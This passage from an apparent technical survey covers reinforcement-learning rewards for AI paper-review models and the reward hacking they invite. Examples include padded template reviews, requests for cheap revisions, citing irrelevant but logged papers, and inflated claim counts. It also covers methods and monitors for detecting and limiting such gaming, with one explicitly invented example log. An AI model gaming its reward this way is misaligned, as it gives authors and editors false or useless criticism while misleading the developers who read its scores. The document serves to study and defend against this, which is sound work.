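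Thirteen authors then judged comments on their own papers, with 62 to 65 comments from each model:

| Model | Comments judged valid | Comments the author would act on | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 41.5% | 32.3% | 2.25 |
| GoodPoint after DPO | 58.1% | 40.3% | 2.77 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 72.3% | 56.9% | 3.40 |

The trained model's lead over the untrained one was statistically significant for helpfulness and specificity, but not for validity or whether the author would act on the comments. A larger commercial model without this training did better on all four measures.

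Authors' approval has a weakness as a reward, because authors who want a higher rating have good reason to agree with reviewers, especially when a request is easy to meet. Mun and colleagues acknowledge this incentive, and a check on their labels suggests that it matters. Two of the researchers labelled 111 comments for whether the authors had agreed, and gave the same label 87.4% of the time. But Cohen's κ was 0.00, no better than chance, because nearly all the comments got the same label. If authors agree with almost every comment, their agreement gives little information about which comments are good.

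A review model could exploit this by asking for things that authors readily promise. In the medical scan example, a request to discuss limitations would probably succeed, and so would a request for another dataset that the authors postpone to future work. If a reviewer pointed out the leaked test data, the authors might dispute it, and the comment would count as a failure. There is a hint of this in the results. After SFT, most of the increase in successful comments that human reviewers had not made came from one category, requests for experiments on more datasets. DPO spread the gains over more categories.

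*ActReview* is similarly limited because its benchmark includes only weaknesses that authors could plausibly fix, which leaves out irreparable flaws and disputes about novelty. Goldberg and colleagues found that authors also give lower ratings to reviews that recommend rejection, so a reward based on authors' reactions needs another source for the criticisms they would rather not receive.

### Agreement with human reviewers

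Human ratings are an obvious second source, since conferences collect them anyway. Zeng, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewRL*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write a review and a rating from 1 to 10. Half of the reward came from rules and half from a judge. The main rule rewards a predicted rating ŝ for being close to the average human rating s:

exp(−(s − ŝ)² / 2σ²)

If σ is set to 1 for illustration, a perfect prediction earns 1, one that is off by one point earns 0.61, and one that is off by two points earns 0.14. The rules also deduct points for missing sections. The judge, a 14-billion-parameter model, gives 1 if it ranks the new review above a reference review and 0 otherwise.

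Many of the training papers had average ratings between 5 and 6, which again makes a typical rating a safe guess. When Zeng and colleagues skipped SFT, the ratings collapsed to around 6. Showing the model more papers with very high or very low ratings helped only partly. When they also used SFT, the model used the whole scale. On 472 papers from ICLR 2025, the rank correlation between its ratings and the human ones rose from 0.335 after SFT to 0.634 after reinforcement learning. The researchers had chosen these papers to represent every part of the scale about equally, which makes a high correlation easier to achieve than on ordinary submissions.

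Zeng and colleagues also trained a version without the judge, which shows what the ratings contribute to the text. A separate language model marked the reviews from 1 to 5:

| Version | Analytical depth | Correctness of claims | Actionable insights |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 3.99 | 4.18 | 3.97 |
| Reinforcement learning without the judge | 3.96 | 4.17 | 3.90 |
| Reinforcement learning with the judge | 4.18 | 4.52 | 4.12 |

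Rewarding accurate ratings did not improve the text of the reviews. This is expected, because two reviews with the same rating earn the same reward under that rule, whatever else they contain. All the measured improvement in the text depended on the judge, which can favour detail and polish, and no people compared the reviews. The reviews grew longer over the first ten of the 15 training steps, but that alone does not show that they got worse.

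Su, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate*, wanted to avoid using judges, because judgements vary with the model and the prompt. They call their reward "objective" because fixed rules and a fixed similarity model compute it. They used it to train two models with 30 billion parameters, InternReviewer to write reviews and InternAdvocate to write rebuttals. Both can search a database of papers while writing.

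The table shows InternReviewer's average for each of the reward's five parts on test papers, before and after training. The figures for resemblance and the shares of the gain are calculated from the researchers' averages and formula.

| What the reward measures | Before | After | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance to a human review of the same paper | −0.46 | −0.18 | 7% |
| Required sections and a length of 2,000 to 10,000 characters | 1.49 | 1.50 | under 1% |
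| A suitable number of search steps | 0.76 | 1.00 | 6% |
| Consistent citations and reference list | −0.93 | 0.79 | 44% |
| Every reference appears in the search log | −0.82 | 0.86 | 43% |
| Total | 0.05 | 3.97 | |

Nearly nine tenths of the gain came from citing papers in the right format and citing only papers that the search had returned. That is useful, because invented references are a real fault and checking references against a log takes little judgement. It also explains why the total can rise so far without a comparable improvement in the criticism. Annotators preferred InternReviewer's reviews to human ones in 85% of comparisons, compared with 80% for the same model before training and 90% for GPT-5.2. All the reported percentages are multiples of five, as they would be with 20 comparisons per system. If that was the number, training gained InternReviewer one extra win.

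The reward is "objective" in the sense that a program computes it, but that doesn't mean it measures the right thing. The log shows that the model found a paper, but not that the paper supports the sentence citing it. A review could wrongly call a method unoriginal, cite a real but irrelevant paper from the log, and still earn full marks for its references. The limit on searches can also do harm, because if a model needs an extra search to settle a question of novelty, that part of its reward can drop from +1 to −0.6. As with GEM, rewarding a model for resembling a human review also rewards it for repeating that reviewer's mistakes.

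Annotators preferred InternAdvocate's rebuttals to human ones 80% of the time. If authors start using models like this, their rebuttals will reveal less about what they themselves accept, and will be less useful for training systems such as ActReview.

### Later citations

Reviewers sometimes reject papers that turn out to be influential, and a model that copies their ratings will copy those decisions as well. Rasool, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ReviewGuard*, therefore rewarded ratings that matched the paper's later citations. They first fine-tuned Qwen2-7B-Instruct on 16,861 papers with their reviews, then applied GRPO to 5,567 accepted papers. If a paper has c citations, its target is c/5, up to a maximum of 10. A review with rating r earns

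10 − 1.8 × |r − target|

plus a bonus of 4 if the paper has more than 150 citations and the rating is at least 7. A paper with 20 citations, for example, has a target of 4. A rating of 4 earns 10 points, a rating of 6 earns 6.4 and a rating of 8 earns 2.8.

The main test used 2,365 papers that a conference had rejected and another venue later published, none of them used in training. The rank correlation between the model's ratings and citations was 0.612. Rasool and colleagues emphasise the 1,000 most-cited of these papers, on which the correlation was 0.776, compared with 0.681 after SFT alone and 0.492 for the human ratings. An editor could not have identified those 1,000 papers in advance, so 0.612 is the more relevant figure. If an editor had used a rating of 7 as the threshold for a second look, the model would have flagged 9.5% of the 211 papers that later received at least 29 citations,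 compared with 1.4% for the human ratings.

The model predicts citations better than reviewers do, but it can do so without assessing the research. Its input, including the prompt, is limited to 2,048 tokens, which is enough for the title, the abstract and the opening of the paper. In the medical scans example, the sentence that reveals the leak would probably come after that cut-off. Removing the body text changed the correlation by less than 0.04. Simple statistical models that used only details such as the topic, year, venue and authors reached a correlation of 0.53 on the 1,000 most-cited papers, also above the human ratings.

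The reviews themselves did not improve. In a small blinded study of 40 submissions, the model scored 3.84 for factual accuracy, compared with 3.92 before the citation training, and five of its 40 reviews contained important unsupported claims. The reward depends only on the rating, so training reinforces the whole review, including any false criticism, when its rating is close to the target.

Citations are a poor measure of soundness because researchers cite papers for many reasons, such as using a dataset, comparing their results with a popular method or pointing out a mistake. MMBench, a set of test questions for models that handle images and text, had an average human rating of 5.25, a rating of 7.70 from ReviewGuard and 1,618 citations. Those citations show that many people found it useful, but a reviewer's doubts about how it was built could still have been right. A careful proof in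 a small field may also get only ten citations in ten years.

A paper's age also distorts its target, because the formula uses the raw number of citations. A paper published a few months before the count, with three citations, gets a target of 0.6, which is below the lowest rating the model can give. When Rasool and colleagues adjusted the reward for field and year, the correlation with similarly adjusted citations rose only slightly, from 0.623 to 0.641.

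Rejected papers raise another difficulty, because people cite the version published later. Suppose a reviewer gives the medical scans paper a 3 because of the leak. The authors then separate the data properly, rerun the tests and publish a sound paper that gets 100 citations. The citations would make the reviewer's 3 look badly wrong, even though the criticism made the paper worth citing. Rasool and colleagues did not compare the rejected and published versions, and they say their results do not show that the rejections were mistakes. They describe citations as a measure of attention and recommend the score only as an optional signal for editors.

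A model trained on this reward will tend to favour fashionable topics, new datasets and confident abstracts. Authors could learn to supply these. Hatzel and colleagues found that cosmetic edits sometimes worked on the prompted reviewers they tested. Rasool and colleagues did not test whether rewriting a paper would raise its rating.

### Planting the fault first

A developer can avoid much of this uncertainty by putting an error into a paper and rewarding the model for finding it. The developer then knows the right answer, as with a mathematics problem, and does not have to wait for authors or citations.

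OpenAI tried a version of this with code. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, to find errors in code written by ChatGPT. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into the code and describe each one as if they had caught it in a code review. To keep the bugs difficult, the contractors checked that an existing model missed each one in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked three machine-written critiques alongside their own description. The researchers trained a reward model to predict these rankings, then used PPO to train CriticGPT to score highly on the reward model.

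The planted bug therefore served to make the contractors' rankings more reliable and was not itself the reward. The contractors knew about at least one serious problem and could see which critiques had missed it. Models trained using only rankings of critiques of unaltered code did much worse. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the contractors agreed less often when they had no known bug to refer to.

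CriticGPT caught more planted bugs than contractors who had a median of five years' experience with Python and spent about 50 minutes on each task. For errors that ChatGPT had made by itself, contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time. But the models also invented far more bugs than people did. Critiques with more claims were more likely to include the real bug, and models that invented more bugs also caught more real ones.

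McAleese and colleagues could not remove this trade-off, so they made it adjustable. Their program generates 28 critiques of each piece of code and keeps the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + k × number of passages criticised

A larger k favours longer critiques, which miss fewer bugs but invent more. The researchers did not know which value of k was best. When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, the edited versions were about as thorough as the originals and contained fewer invented bugs, so a person could improve on what adjusting k alone achieved.

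A reward for reviewing papers would have the same trade-off. As with the rubric weights, the size of the deduction for a false claim determines how sure the model must be for a guess to raise its expected reward. With no deduction, the best strategy is to list every fault a paper could have.

Deducting reward for invented faults is difficult because real papers have faults of their own. A developer who plants a leak in the medical scans paper knows that a complaint about the leak is correct, but not whether a complaint about the statistics is false. If the developer treated every unplanted fault as invented, the model would learn to ignore real problems. If a judge decided which complaints were false, its errors would affect the reward again.

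The developer can partly solve this by rewarding the model for reporting the leak in the altered version of the paper and penalising it for reporting the same leak in the original. A complaint that appears in reviews of both versions then gains nothing overall, and criticisms of other parts of the paper do not affect the reward. This would remove the incentive for template reviews like the invented Review B, at least for the kinds of fault the developer plants.

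The model could still learn to spot signs of editing instead of scientific errors. If the developer changes a number in a table but not in the abstract, the model can find the mismatch without understanding the experiment. McAleese and colleagues trained other models to tell altered code from unaltered code. Small models struggled, but performance improved steadily with size, so a large model might well find such clues. They also warn that planted bugs differ from natural ones. The difference is likely to be greater in research papers, because many serious faults lie in a study's design and affect every section.

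GoodPoint, by Mun and colleagues, uses part of this idea but plants the defects in review comments instead of papers. GPT-5 mini took successful comments and made each one worse in a single respect, by making it generic, vague, inaccurate, trivial or rude. DPO then trained the model to prefer the original. This is much cheaper than paying experts to plant faults in papers, and it penalises false statements directly. However, the model learns to avoid the kinds of false statement that GPT-5 mini invents, which may differ from those it tends to make itself, and this step does not reward it for finding a fault that the human reviewer missed.

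These sources of reward have different weaknesses, so a developer could combine them. For example, asking for another dataset may please authors but does not help find a planted leak. But if the rewards are simply added together, easy gains from one source can hide a lack of progress on another, as the citation checks did for InternReviewer.

| Source of the reward | What it anchors | Delay or cost | Likely exploit |
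|---|---|---|---|
| Author responses | Whether authors accept a criticism and what they would change | Weeks; few venues publish them | Ask for cheap, familiar revisions and avoid fatal flaws |
| Human ratings | The overall rating | Weeks; several reviewers per paper | Guess a typical rating, whatever the review says |
| Human review text | Which points a reviewer raised | Weeks; one or more reviews per paper | Repeat common remarks, including mistaken ones |
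| Search logs | Whether the model found the papers it cites | Immediate and cheap | Cite real papers that do not support the claim |
| Later citations | How much attention a paper receives | Years | Favour popular topics and datasets |
| Planted faults | Whether the review names a particular fault | No delay, but skilled work for each fault | List every possible fault, or look for signs of editing |

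## Detecting and limiting reward hacking during training

A developer cannot tell from the training score alone whether the reviews are improving, whichever reward they choose. They also need other measurements from the first update onwards, a rule for stopping, and some idea of what to change before trying again.

Researchers have tested few of the available methods on reviews. Taechoyotin and Acuna noticed criticism falling in REM-CTX because they tracked each part of its reward separately. They also read samples of REMOR's reviews. Su and colleagues rewarded InternReviewer for staying within a length range. *ActReview* gave no reward to comments that broke a hard constraint, and drew its rubrics from the model's own attempts. None of these studies measured how much these steps reduced reward hacking. The evidence for the other methods below comes from medical, scientific and general questions.

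### What to log at each checkpoint

Developers should set aside about 50 papers that the model never trains on and have every checkpoint review them, starting with the untrained model and then saving a checkpoint every 20 to 25 updates. Longer intervals are risky because reward hacking can develop quickly. In five of the six runs where Wang and colleagues saw a model exploit a planted bias, the shortcut became at least 40% more common within 100 steps of its onset. The medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* lost 20 points on the doctors' criteria in its first 50 steps.

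For each checkpoint, record:

- the training judge's score, using the full rubric
- a reference panel's score with the same rubric, and how often the panel prefers the new review to the starting model's when it has no rubric
- the average length, and the share of reviews that reach the length limit
- each aspect score or criterion separately
- the number of claims each review makes about the paper
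- experts' verdicts on a small sample, including which claims are false

The panel is the main expense. A run as long as REMOR's, with 864 updates, would have about 35 checkpoints. If the papers average 15,000 words, three judges applying the rubric to 50 reviews at each checkpoint would have to read roughly 79 million words in total. It would be cheaper to use one strong judge at every checkpoint and the whole panel at every fourth. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang and colleagues monitored their runs with a single judge that was stronger than the training judge and cost 20 times as much per token.

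The warning sign is a change in direction, when the training judge's score keeps rising and the stronger judge's score starts to fall.

Comparing each paper's review with earlier reviews of the same paper can help detect reward hacking. When Mahmoud and colleagues pooled all their questions, answers that met more of the rubric did not seem to contain more false claims, because hard questions led to both low scores and many errors. The link between higher scores and more false claims appeared only when they followed each question through training. Difficult papers could hide the same pattern in reviews if all papers are pooled.

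The experts should not know which checkpoint a review came from. It makes sense to give them some reviews chosen at random and some with the highest training scores, because exploits will be most common among the high-scoring reviews.

### How hacking would look in the log

These invented figures are for a review model trained on a rubric, with 50 test papers and 20 reviews read by experts at each checkpoint:

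| Measure | Step 100 | Step 200 | Step 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training judge's score | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| Panel's score, same rubric | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Panel prefers it to the starting model's review, no rubric | 58% | 63% | 41% |
| Average length in words | 520 | 640 | 1,150 |
| Makes a suggestion (panel) | 70% | 88% | 99% |
| Names the paper's most serious flaw (panel) | 22% | 31% | 30% |
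| Claims about the paper, per review | 14 | 17 | 33 |
| False claims per review (experts) | 1.4 | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| Reviews that experts would find useful as editors | 11 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

From step 100 to step 200, the model improves. The training judge gives higher scores than the panel, but both scores rise, and the model names the most serious flaw more often.

By step 300 the training score has risen by another 0.11, while the panel's score has fallen slightly. The reviews are 80% longer and nearly all make a suggestion, but they are no better at finding the serious flaw. The proportion of claims that are false has risen only from 9% to 11%, but the reviews make almost twice as many claims, so an author has to deal with more than twice as many false ones. A developer who logged only the error rate would therefore miss most of the damage.

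The fall from 13 useful reviews to 8 could easily be due to chance in a sample of 20. It is convincing only because the panel's verdicts, review length and the number of false claims all changed at the same time.

If the panel's rubric score had instead risen to 0.60 at step 300 while its preference without the rubric still fell to 41%, the main problem would be the rubric.

### When to stop

A simple rule is to stop training when neither of the panel's measures has improved for three checkpoints in a row, and to keep the best checkpoint before that. Waiting for three avoids stopping because of one noisy result. Picking the best of 35 checkpoints by the panel's score is a mild form of best-of-n selection, so the chosen model's score will be slightly too high, and testing it on a fresh set of papers gives a fairer estimate.

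In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal called the self-internalization gap, which needs no outside judge. They reason that a model that has learned what the rubric asks for should write much the same answer whether or not it can see the rubric.

To calculate the gap for a review model, a developer would:

1. Put the rubric in the model's instructions and have it write ten reviews of each test paper.
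2. Calculate the average log probability per token that the model gives each of these reviews with the rubric in view.
3. Remove the rubric and calculate the same average for the same reviews.
4. Subtract the result of step 2 from that of step 3, and average over all the reviews.

In symbols,

Δ = mean(ℓ_without − ℓ_with)

where ℓ is the average log probability per token. Δ is normally negative, because the reviews came from the model with the rubric in view. Suppose the averages are −0.80 with the rubric and −1.10 without it. Then Δ is −0.30, which means that removing the rubric makes each token about 26% less likely on average (e^−0.30 = 0.74). If Δ rises to −0.15 over the next few checkpoints and then falls back to −0.22, the model has stopped moving towards the reviews it writes with the rubric's help, and the developer should consider stopping.

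Within each of the four main runs, Δ had a correlation of 0.91–0.97 with the panel's score, but two curves that both climb for most of a run will correlate closely even if they diverge at the end, so the position of the peak matters more. Δ peaked within 100 steps of the panel's score in every run, though the runs lasted only about 475 steps. The training judge's score always peaked at or near the final checkpoint, so it gave no signal to stop earlier. With the weak medical judge and models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the checkpoint with the highest Δ had a panel score at most 0.13% below the best, compared with 0.45–1.81% below for the checkpoint the training judge scored highest.

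Mahmoud and colleagues ruled out two ways the signal could mislead. The panel's scores for answers written with the rubric stayed high throughout, so a decline in their quality does not explain a rise in Δ. Growing length does not explain it either, because answers grew most in the runs with weak judges, where Δ stalled or fell.

A more serious limitation is that the gap cannot reveal what the rubric leaves out. In the medical run with the strong judge, Δ kept rising to the end, although the panel, judging without a rubric, mostly preferred the original model's answers. If a review rubric rewards padding, the reviews the model writes when shown the rubric will be padded too, and Δ will rise as the model learns to pad without seeing it. The gap also does not suit a score like REMOR's, which has no rubric to show the model. Nobody appears to have tried it on reviews, where scoring ten long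 texts twice for every paper would take a lot of computation.

### Finding where the hacking began

Once signs of a problem appear in the log, the developer needs to know what the model learned to exploit and when, so that they can return to a checkpoint from before it started. This is hard to study in ordinary training because nobody knows the right answer. CHERRL, the set-up in which Wang and colleagues planted the biases, avoids this by recording the bonus for the planted feature separately from the ordinary judge's score.

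The researchers date the onset of reward hacking to the first step at which the reward has diverged from the ordinary score and the feature has become common among high-scoring answers. Both conditions need a threshold, so they tried 12 pairs of thresholds and took the most frequent onset step. In one run, the onset ranged from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds, even though the researchers had planted the bias themselves.

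They then built an agent, a language model with tools for searching and analysing the training log. It sees the prompts, the answers, the rubrics and the total scores, but not the separate bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, guesses what the model is exploiting, counts how often that feature appears, and narrows down the step at which it took off. The best version gave these estimates:

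| Planted preference | Task | Onset (range across thresholds) | Agent's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Particular words | Following instructions | 116 (115–161) | 132 |
| Set format | Following instructions | 301 (301–443) | 383 |
| Self-praise | Following instructions | 478 (478–492) | 482 |
| Good wishes | Medical | 68 (68–79) | 75 |
| Particular words | Medical | 91 (91–95) | 86 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 460 (460–466) | 454 |

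It was never more than 16 steps off, except on the format run. General-purpose coding agents also found the exploits but dated them less accurately. Two simpler monitors, which looked at each step by itself, missed three of the six. Monitors like these would plausibly miss exploits in reviews too, because a single review that asks for more experiments looks normal, and the problem shows only when every review starts asking for them.

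All six runs contained hacking, so the test could not measure a false-alarm rate. Each run also had only one planted bias, with a clear signature. A review model's output might slowly become vaguer, longer and kinder at the same time, which would make it harder to tell when the hacking began.

A developer can use the method without the agent. Listing the most common five-word phrases at each checkpoint takes almost no effort and would catch a spreading template. It also helps to plant a bias in a short trial run, such as a bonus for calling the paper "timely", to test whether it shows up in the log and whether the expert readers notice it. If both checks miss the planted bias, they will probably miss unknown exploits too.

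### Changing the reward

Restarting from an earlier checkpoint with the same reward will probably lead to the same exploit. The log suggests what to change:

| What the log shows | Likely fault | Change to try |
|---|---|---|
| The training judge's score rises and the panel's score with the same rubric falls | The judge gives credit wrongly | A stronger judge or narrower criteria |
| Both rubric scores rise, but the panel without a rubric prefers earlier reviews | The rubric leaves something out | Repair the rubric, or update it during training |
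| Easy criteria approach 100% while the decisive ones stay flat | Easy points make up for missing hard ones | Group the criteria |
| One template spreads across unrelated papers | A few criteria reward it at every step | Drop criteria at random |

#### Repairing the rubric

*Rubric Armor*, by Yang and colleagues, looks for gaps in the rubric before training starts. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious defect. If the usual judge gives it full marks and a separate judge agrees that the defect is serious, another model rewrites the rubric. The new version replaces the old one only if the bad answer fails at least one criterion and a reviewing model approves the change. The process runs for up to seven rounds and stops early after three without an accepted change.

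If a rubric includes the criterion "makes a suggestion", the attacker might write that the authors should discuss their results further. The repaired criterion might then require a specific change that is not already in the paper.

With the repaired rubrics, a judge picked the better of two answers 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics a model wrote in one go and 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics hardly grew, so the gain came from better criteria rather than more of them. Accuracy dropped to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing out the bad answer.

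The effect on training was smaller. The researchers trained three models on general questions, and the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, often narrowly. For the strongest model, the length-adjusted win rate on one benchmark was 42.4% with repaired rubrics and 41.7% with rubrics written in one go. The researchers did not measure reward hacking directly.

The method requires several rounds of model calls for each rubric, but only once, before training. For reviews, this would take considerable compute because most of the calls would need to include the whole paper. The method also finds only the defects that the attacker generates and the quality judge detects, so a statistical error that neither model can recognise would remain after every round.

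#### Grouping the criteria

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage in medicine to adding up criteria one by one. As a remedy, it proposes protocol-level rubrics, which sort the criteria for each question into two to five groups. An answer earns a group's combined weight only if it meets every criterion in that group. Each group also has a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that cancels the credit whatever else the answer contains.

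The invented rubric for the paper on medical scans could have these groups:

| Group | Weight | Failure clause |
|---|---|---|
| Points out the leaked test scans and explains that they inflate the accuracy | 1.7 | The review buries the leak among minor remarks |
| Proposes a specific remedy and compares the program with the closest earlier method | 1.0 | The remedy is already in the paper |
| Makes no false claim about the paper | 0.9 | None needed |

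Review A, which explains the leak but proposes no remedy, still scores 0.72. A review containing only "some scans appear in both sets" would have scored 0.53 when each criterion counted separately, but now scores 0.25, the same as an empty review.

The criteria need to be grouped carefully, because if the remedy were in the same group as the leak, Review A would lose all credit for finding the fatal flaw. Large groups can also give all the answers being compared the same score, which leaves the model with nothing to learn from. When the researchers put all the criteria into one group, this happened in about two thirds of the sets of answers that GRPO compares.

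Their 4-billion-parameter medical model scored 36.8 on the doctors' criteria after training with protocol-level rubrics, compared with 26.0 after training with a weighted sum. For an 8-billion-parameter model, the figures were 45.8 and 29.5. Scores on the ordinary medical benchmark also rose slightly. But the smaller model had scored 54.1 before any training, so protocol-level rubrics avoided only about 38% of the drop seen with the weighted sum. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can raise its total by writing more to satisfy another group, and the answers still grew from about 3,000 to 9,800 characters.

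A language model does the grouping once for each question before training. The researchers did not measure how grouping affects the cost of judging. They also tried giving partial credit within each group, which did about as well (36.3) and might be safer for reviews, where an incomplete criticism can still be valuable. The hard constraints in *ActReview* work much like failure clauses and are the closest equivalent anyone has used on reviews.

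#### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout ignores a random part of the rubric at each training step. It scores all the reviews of a paper in one GRPO group on the same reduced rubric, because their scores would not otherwise be comparable. A template that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is dropped, while a review that is better in many ways still scores higher.

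Yang and colleagues tried dropping between 20% and 60% of the criteria and found that 30–50% worked best. Late in training, the stronger judge gave their largest science model 57.4% with half the criteria dropped, compared with 50.4% without dropout. The gain in medicine was two points. Dropout hardly changed the peak score but slowed the decline that followed. The science model still fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout, compared with 21.5 without it.

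The smaller gains may be due to chance. The researchers trained most versions only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model with dropout twice. Those runs averaged 26.2% and 23.1%, and the run without dropout averaged 23.2%. The seven-point gain in science is harder to explain by chance.

Dropout is easy to try because it needs only one extra line of code and no extra calls to the judge. When several criteria measure much the same thing, dropping one still leaves the others rewarding the same habit. The researchers therefore also tried dropping similar criteria together, which improved on plain dropout in most of their comparisons. The method is less effective against exploits that help with nearly every criterion, such as padding.

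Review rubrics may be too short for half their criteria to be dropped at random. The medical rubrics had about 30 criteria each, but a review rubric with eight would keep only four, and the criterion about the fatal flaw would be missing half the time. Yang and colleagues suggest always keeping the essential criteria but did not test this.

#### Updating the rubric during training

A rubric written before training may not cover habits that the model picks up later. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds criteria during training. At each step, a second language model compares eight pairs of answers to the same question, with one answer in each pair from the current model and the other from an earlier version. It turns important differences that the rubric does not cover into new criteria, about eight per question after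 removing duplicates. Some of these criteria are meant to discourage gaming, such as one against listing too much.

On one general benchmark, the win rate rose from 46.4% with fixed, human-written rubrics to 55.0% with updated ones. Adjusting for length removed most of that gain, leaving win rates of 28.0% and 30.4%. Scores on difficult science questions rose by about two points. As with *Rubric Armor*, the researchers measured answer quality, not the amount of hacking.

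This change requires the most computation of the four. Every question needs eight comparisons at every step, and on general questions the judge has nearly twice as many criteria to check. For reviews, the judge might have to read a 15,000-word paper for each comparison. A compromise that needs less computation is to pause every hundred steps, have experts read the highest-scoring reviews, and add criteria for whatever they find.

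A changing rubric makes the training score hard to interpret, because a fall may only mean that the criteria have become stricter. The log should therefore record every checkpoint's score on one fixed rubric. With Rubric Dropout, this can be the full rubric, which the judge marks anyway. If the model that compares reviews to write new criteria favours long ones, those criteria may reward the padding they were meant to prevent.

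### Drift penalties, length limits and absence criteria

Most training programs already include a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, give the usual objective as

maximise: average score − β × KL(current model ‖ starting model)

where β sets the strength of the penalty. The exact solution is a standard result. It multiplies the starting model's odds of writing one review instead of another by e^(difference in score / β).

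Suppose the starting model is 100 times as likely to write a specific review as a template, but the template scores 0.2 higher. With β = 0.04, the template's relative likelihood rises by a factor of e^5, or about 148, so the template becomes more likely than the specific review. With β = 0.1, the factor is only e^2, or about 7.4, and the specific review remains about 14 times as likely. These values do not carry over directly to GRPO, which rescales the scores, but the trade-off is the same. A strong penalty suppresses unusual improvements as much as unusual exploits, because it depends on how unlikely a review was at the start, not on the review's quality.

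Mahmoud and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.01 in all their runs, and the models trained with the weak judge still learned to exploit it. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a weight of 0.04 restored the score on the doctors' criteria, but only by keeping the model so close to its starting point that it learned little. The penalty is useful for slowing a run enough to catch problems between checkpoints.

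A length limit removes the simplest exploit, and REMOR-H would probably have benefited from a tight one, since METEOR rewarded nearly every extra word. But under a limit, the model does best by filling the space with whatever scores highest per word, which under REMOR-U's reward means sentences like those in Review B. Answers can also still grow. Mahmoud and colleagues capped them at 2,000 tokens, and they nearly tripled in length within the cap. A limit set too low would also cut off reviews of papers that have many real problems. If most reviews end up just below the limit, the reward still favours length.

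Absence criteria penalise specific faults, such as inventing an experiment or repeating a request. They work only for faults that someone has thought to name and that the judge can detect. Protocol-level rubrics name faults in failure clauses, with mixed results. When the researchers added an unnecessary high-risk test to some medical answers before training, the protocol-level reward fell by 5.8 points, while the ordinary reward hardly changed. After training, though, removing all the failure clauses lowered the score on the doctors' criteria by only 2.3 points, which is within the variation between runs.

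General warnings are easier to write than specific ones but have had mixed results. Rezaei and colleagues added a fixed list of general requirements to every human-written rubric, as earlier researchers had recommended for preventing reward hacking. The win rate on the general benchmark fell from 46.4% to 44.4%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 28.0% to 30.3%. For reviews, the most useful absence criteria will probably come from the expert readers' notes, because those describe faults that this particular model has already started to show.

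## Testing a claim of superhuman reviewing

A developer who calls a review model "superhuman" may mean that its reviews get higher scores than human ones, that people rate them higher, or that they help editors and authors more. Evidence for one of these claims is little evidence for the others. For example, REMOR-U scored more than twice the human average, but this showed only that it gets higher scores, and its developers called for a blinded comparison by experts.

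### Higher scores from a model judge

Goyal and colleagues built ScholarPeer, a system that prompts several agents to search the literature and question a paper before one of them writes the review. A judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then compares the review with all the human reviews of the same paper. The baseline score is 5 out of 10, set by the strongest points in the human reviews. A 6 means slightly better, and a 7 or 8 means clearly superior. A review earns a 9 or 10, labelled "Transformative / Superhuman", only if it uncovers something vital that every human reviewer missed, such as a critical flaw.

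ScholarPeer averaged 6.12 on about 1,800 ICLR submissions, and more than a quarter of its reviews scored 8 or higher. By the judge's scores, a typical ScholarPeer review was therefore slightly better than the best human one. The judge's scores had a correlation of 0.53 with human experts' scores on 100 papers.

The scale is least trustworthy at the top. If every human reviewer missed a flaw, no human review can confirm that it exists, so the mark depends on the judge's own reading of the paper. A review could earn a 9 for a persuasive false claim, or for a single real discovery despite other serious gaps. When Goyal and colleagues summarised the judge's explanations, they found that their own system, ScholarPeer, sometimes overlooked contradictions within a paper that a rival system caught.

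Sahu, Larochelle and colleagues (2025), in *ReviewerToo*, had a judge choose the better of two reviews of the same paper, many times over. They turned the results into Elo ratings, the system used in chess, where a review source rated R_A should beat one rated R_B with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Their best agent, which combined the reviews of several AI reviewers with different personalities, was rated 1657, compared with 540 for the average human reviewer and 1316 for the top 1%. These ratings imply that the judge would prefer the agent's review to an average human reviewer's about 99.8% of the time, and to a top-1% reviewer's about 88% of the time. The ratings contradict the abstract, which says that the AI reviews still trail the strongest experts.

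The judge considered depth, actionability, balance, clarity and helpfulness, none of which measures whether the criticisms are true. The ratings also depended heavily on attitude. A reviewer told to lean towards rejection got 423, while a neutral one using the same model got 1136. The order was different for accept-or-reject decisions. The best agent agreed with the conference 81.8% of the time, compared with 83.9% for the average human reviewer and 92.4% for the top 1%, though the conference had relied on human reviews to decide.

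### Ratings from authors and committee members

At the AAAI-26 conference, people rated AI reviews of live submissions. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) describes the system, which was built on GPT-5 and reviewed all 22,977 papers that entered full review. It examined each paper in five stages, drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. The reviews took less than a day in total and cost under $1 per paper. Each AI review was labelled as such, gave no score or recommendation, and appeared beside at least two human reviews.

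Authors and committee members returned 5,834 questionnaires, each about one review. They rated their agreement with nine statements on a scale from −2 to 2, and AI reviews scored better than human reviews on six. The largest differences in their favour were for identifying technical errors (0.67 points) and raising points the respondent had not considered (0.61). On the other three, respondents thought AI reviews were more likely than human reviews to overemphasise minor issues (by 0.38 points), contain technical errors (0.22) and make wrong or unhelpful suggestions (0.11). In written comments, the most common complaint about AI reviews was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and importance. Other comments said they were too long.

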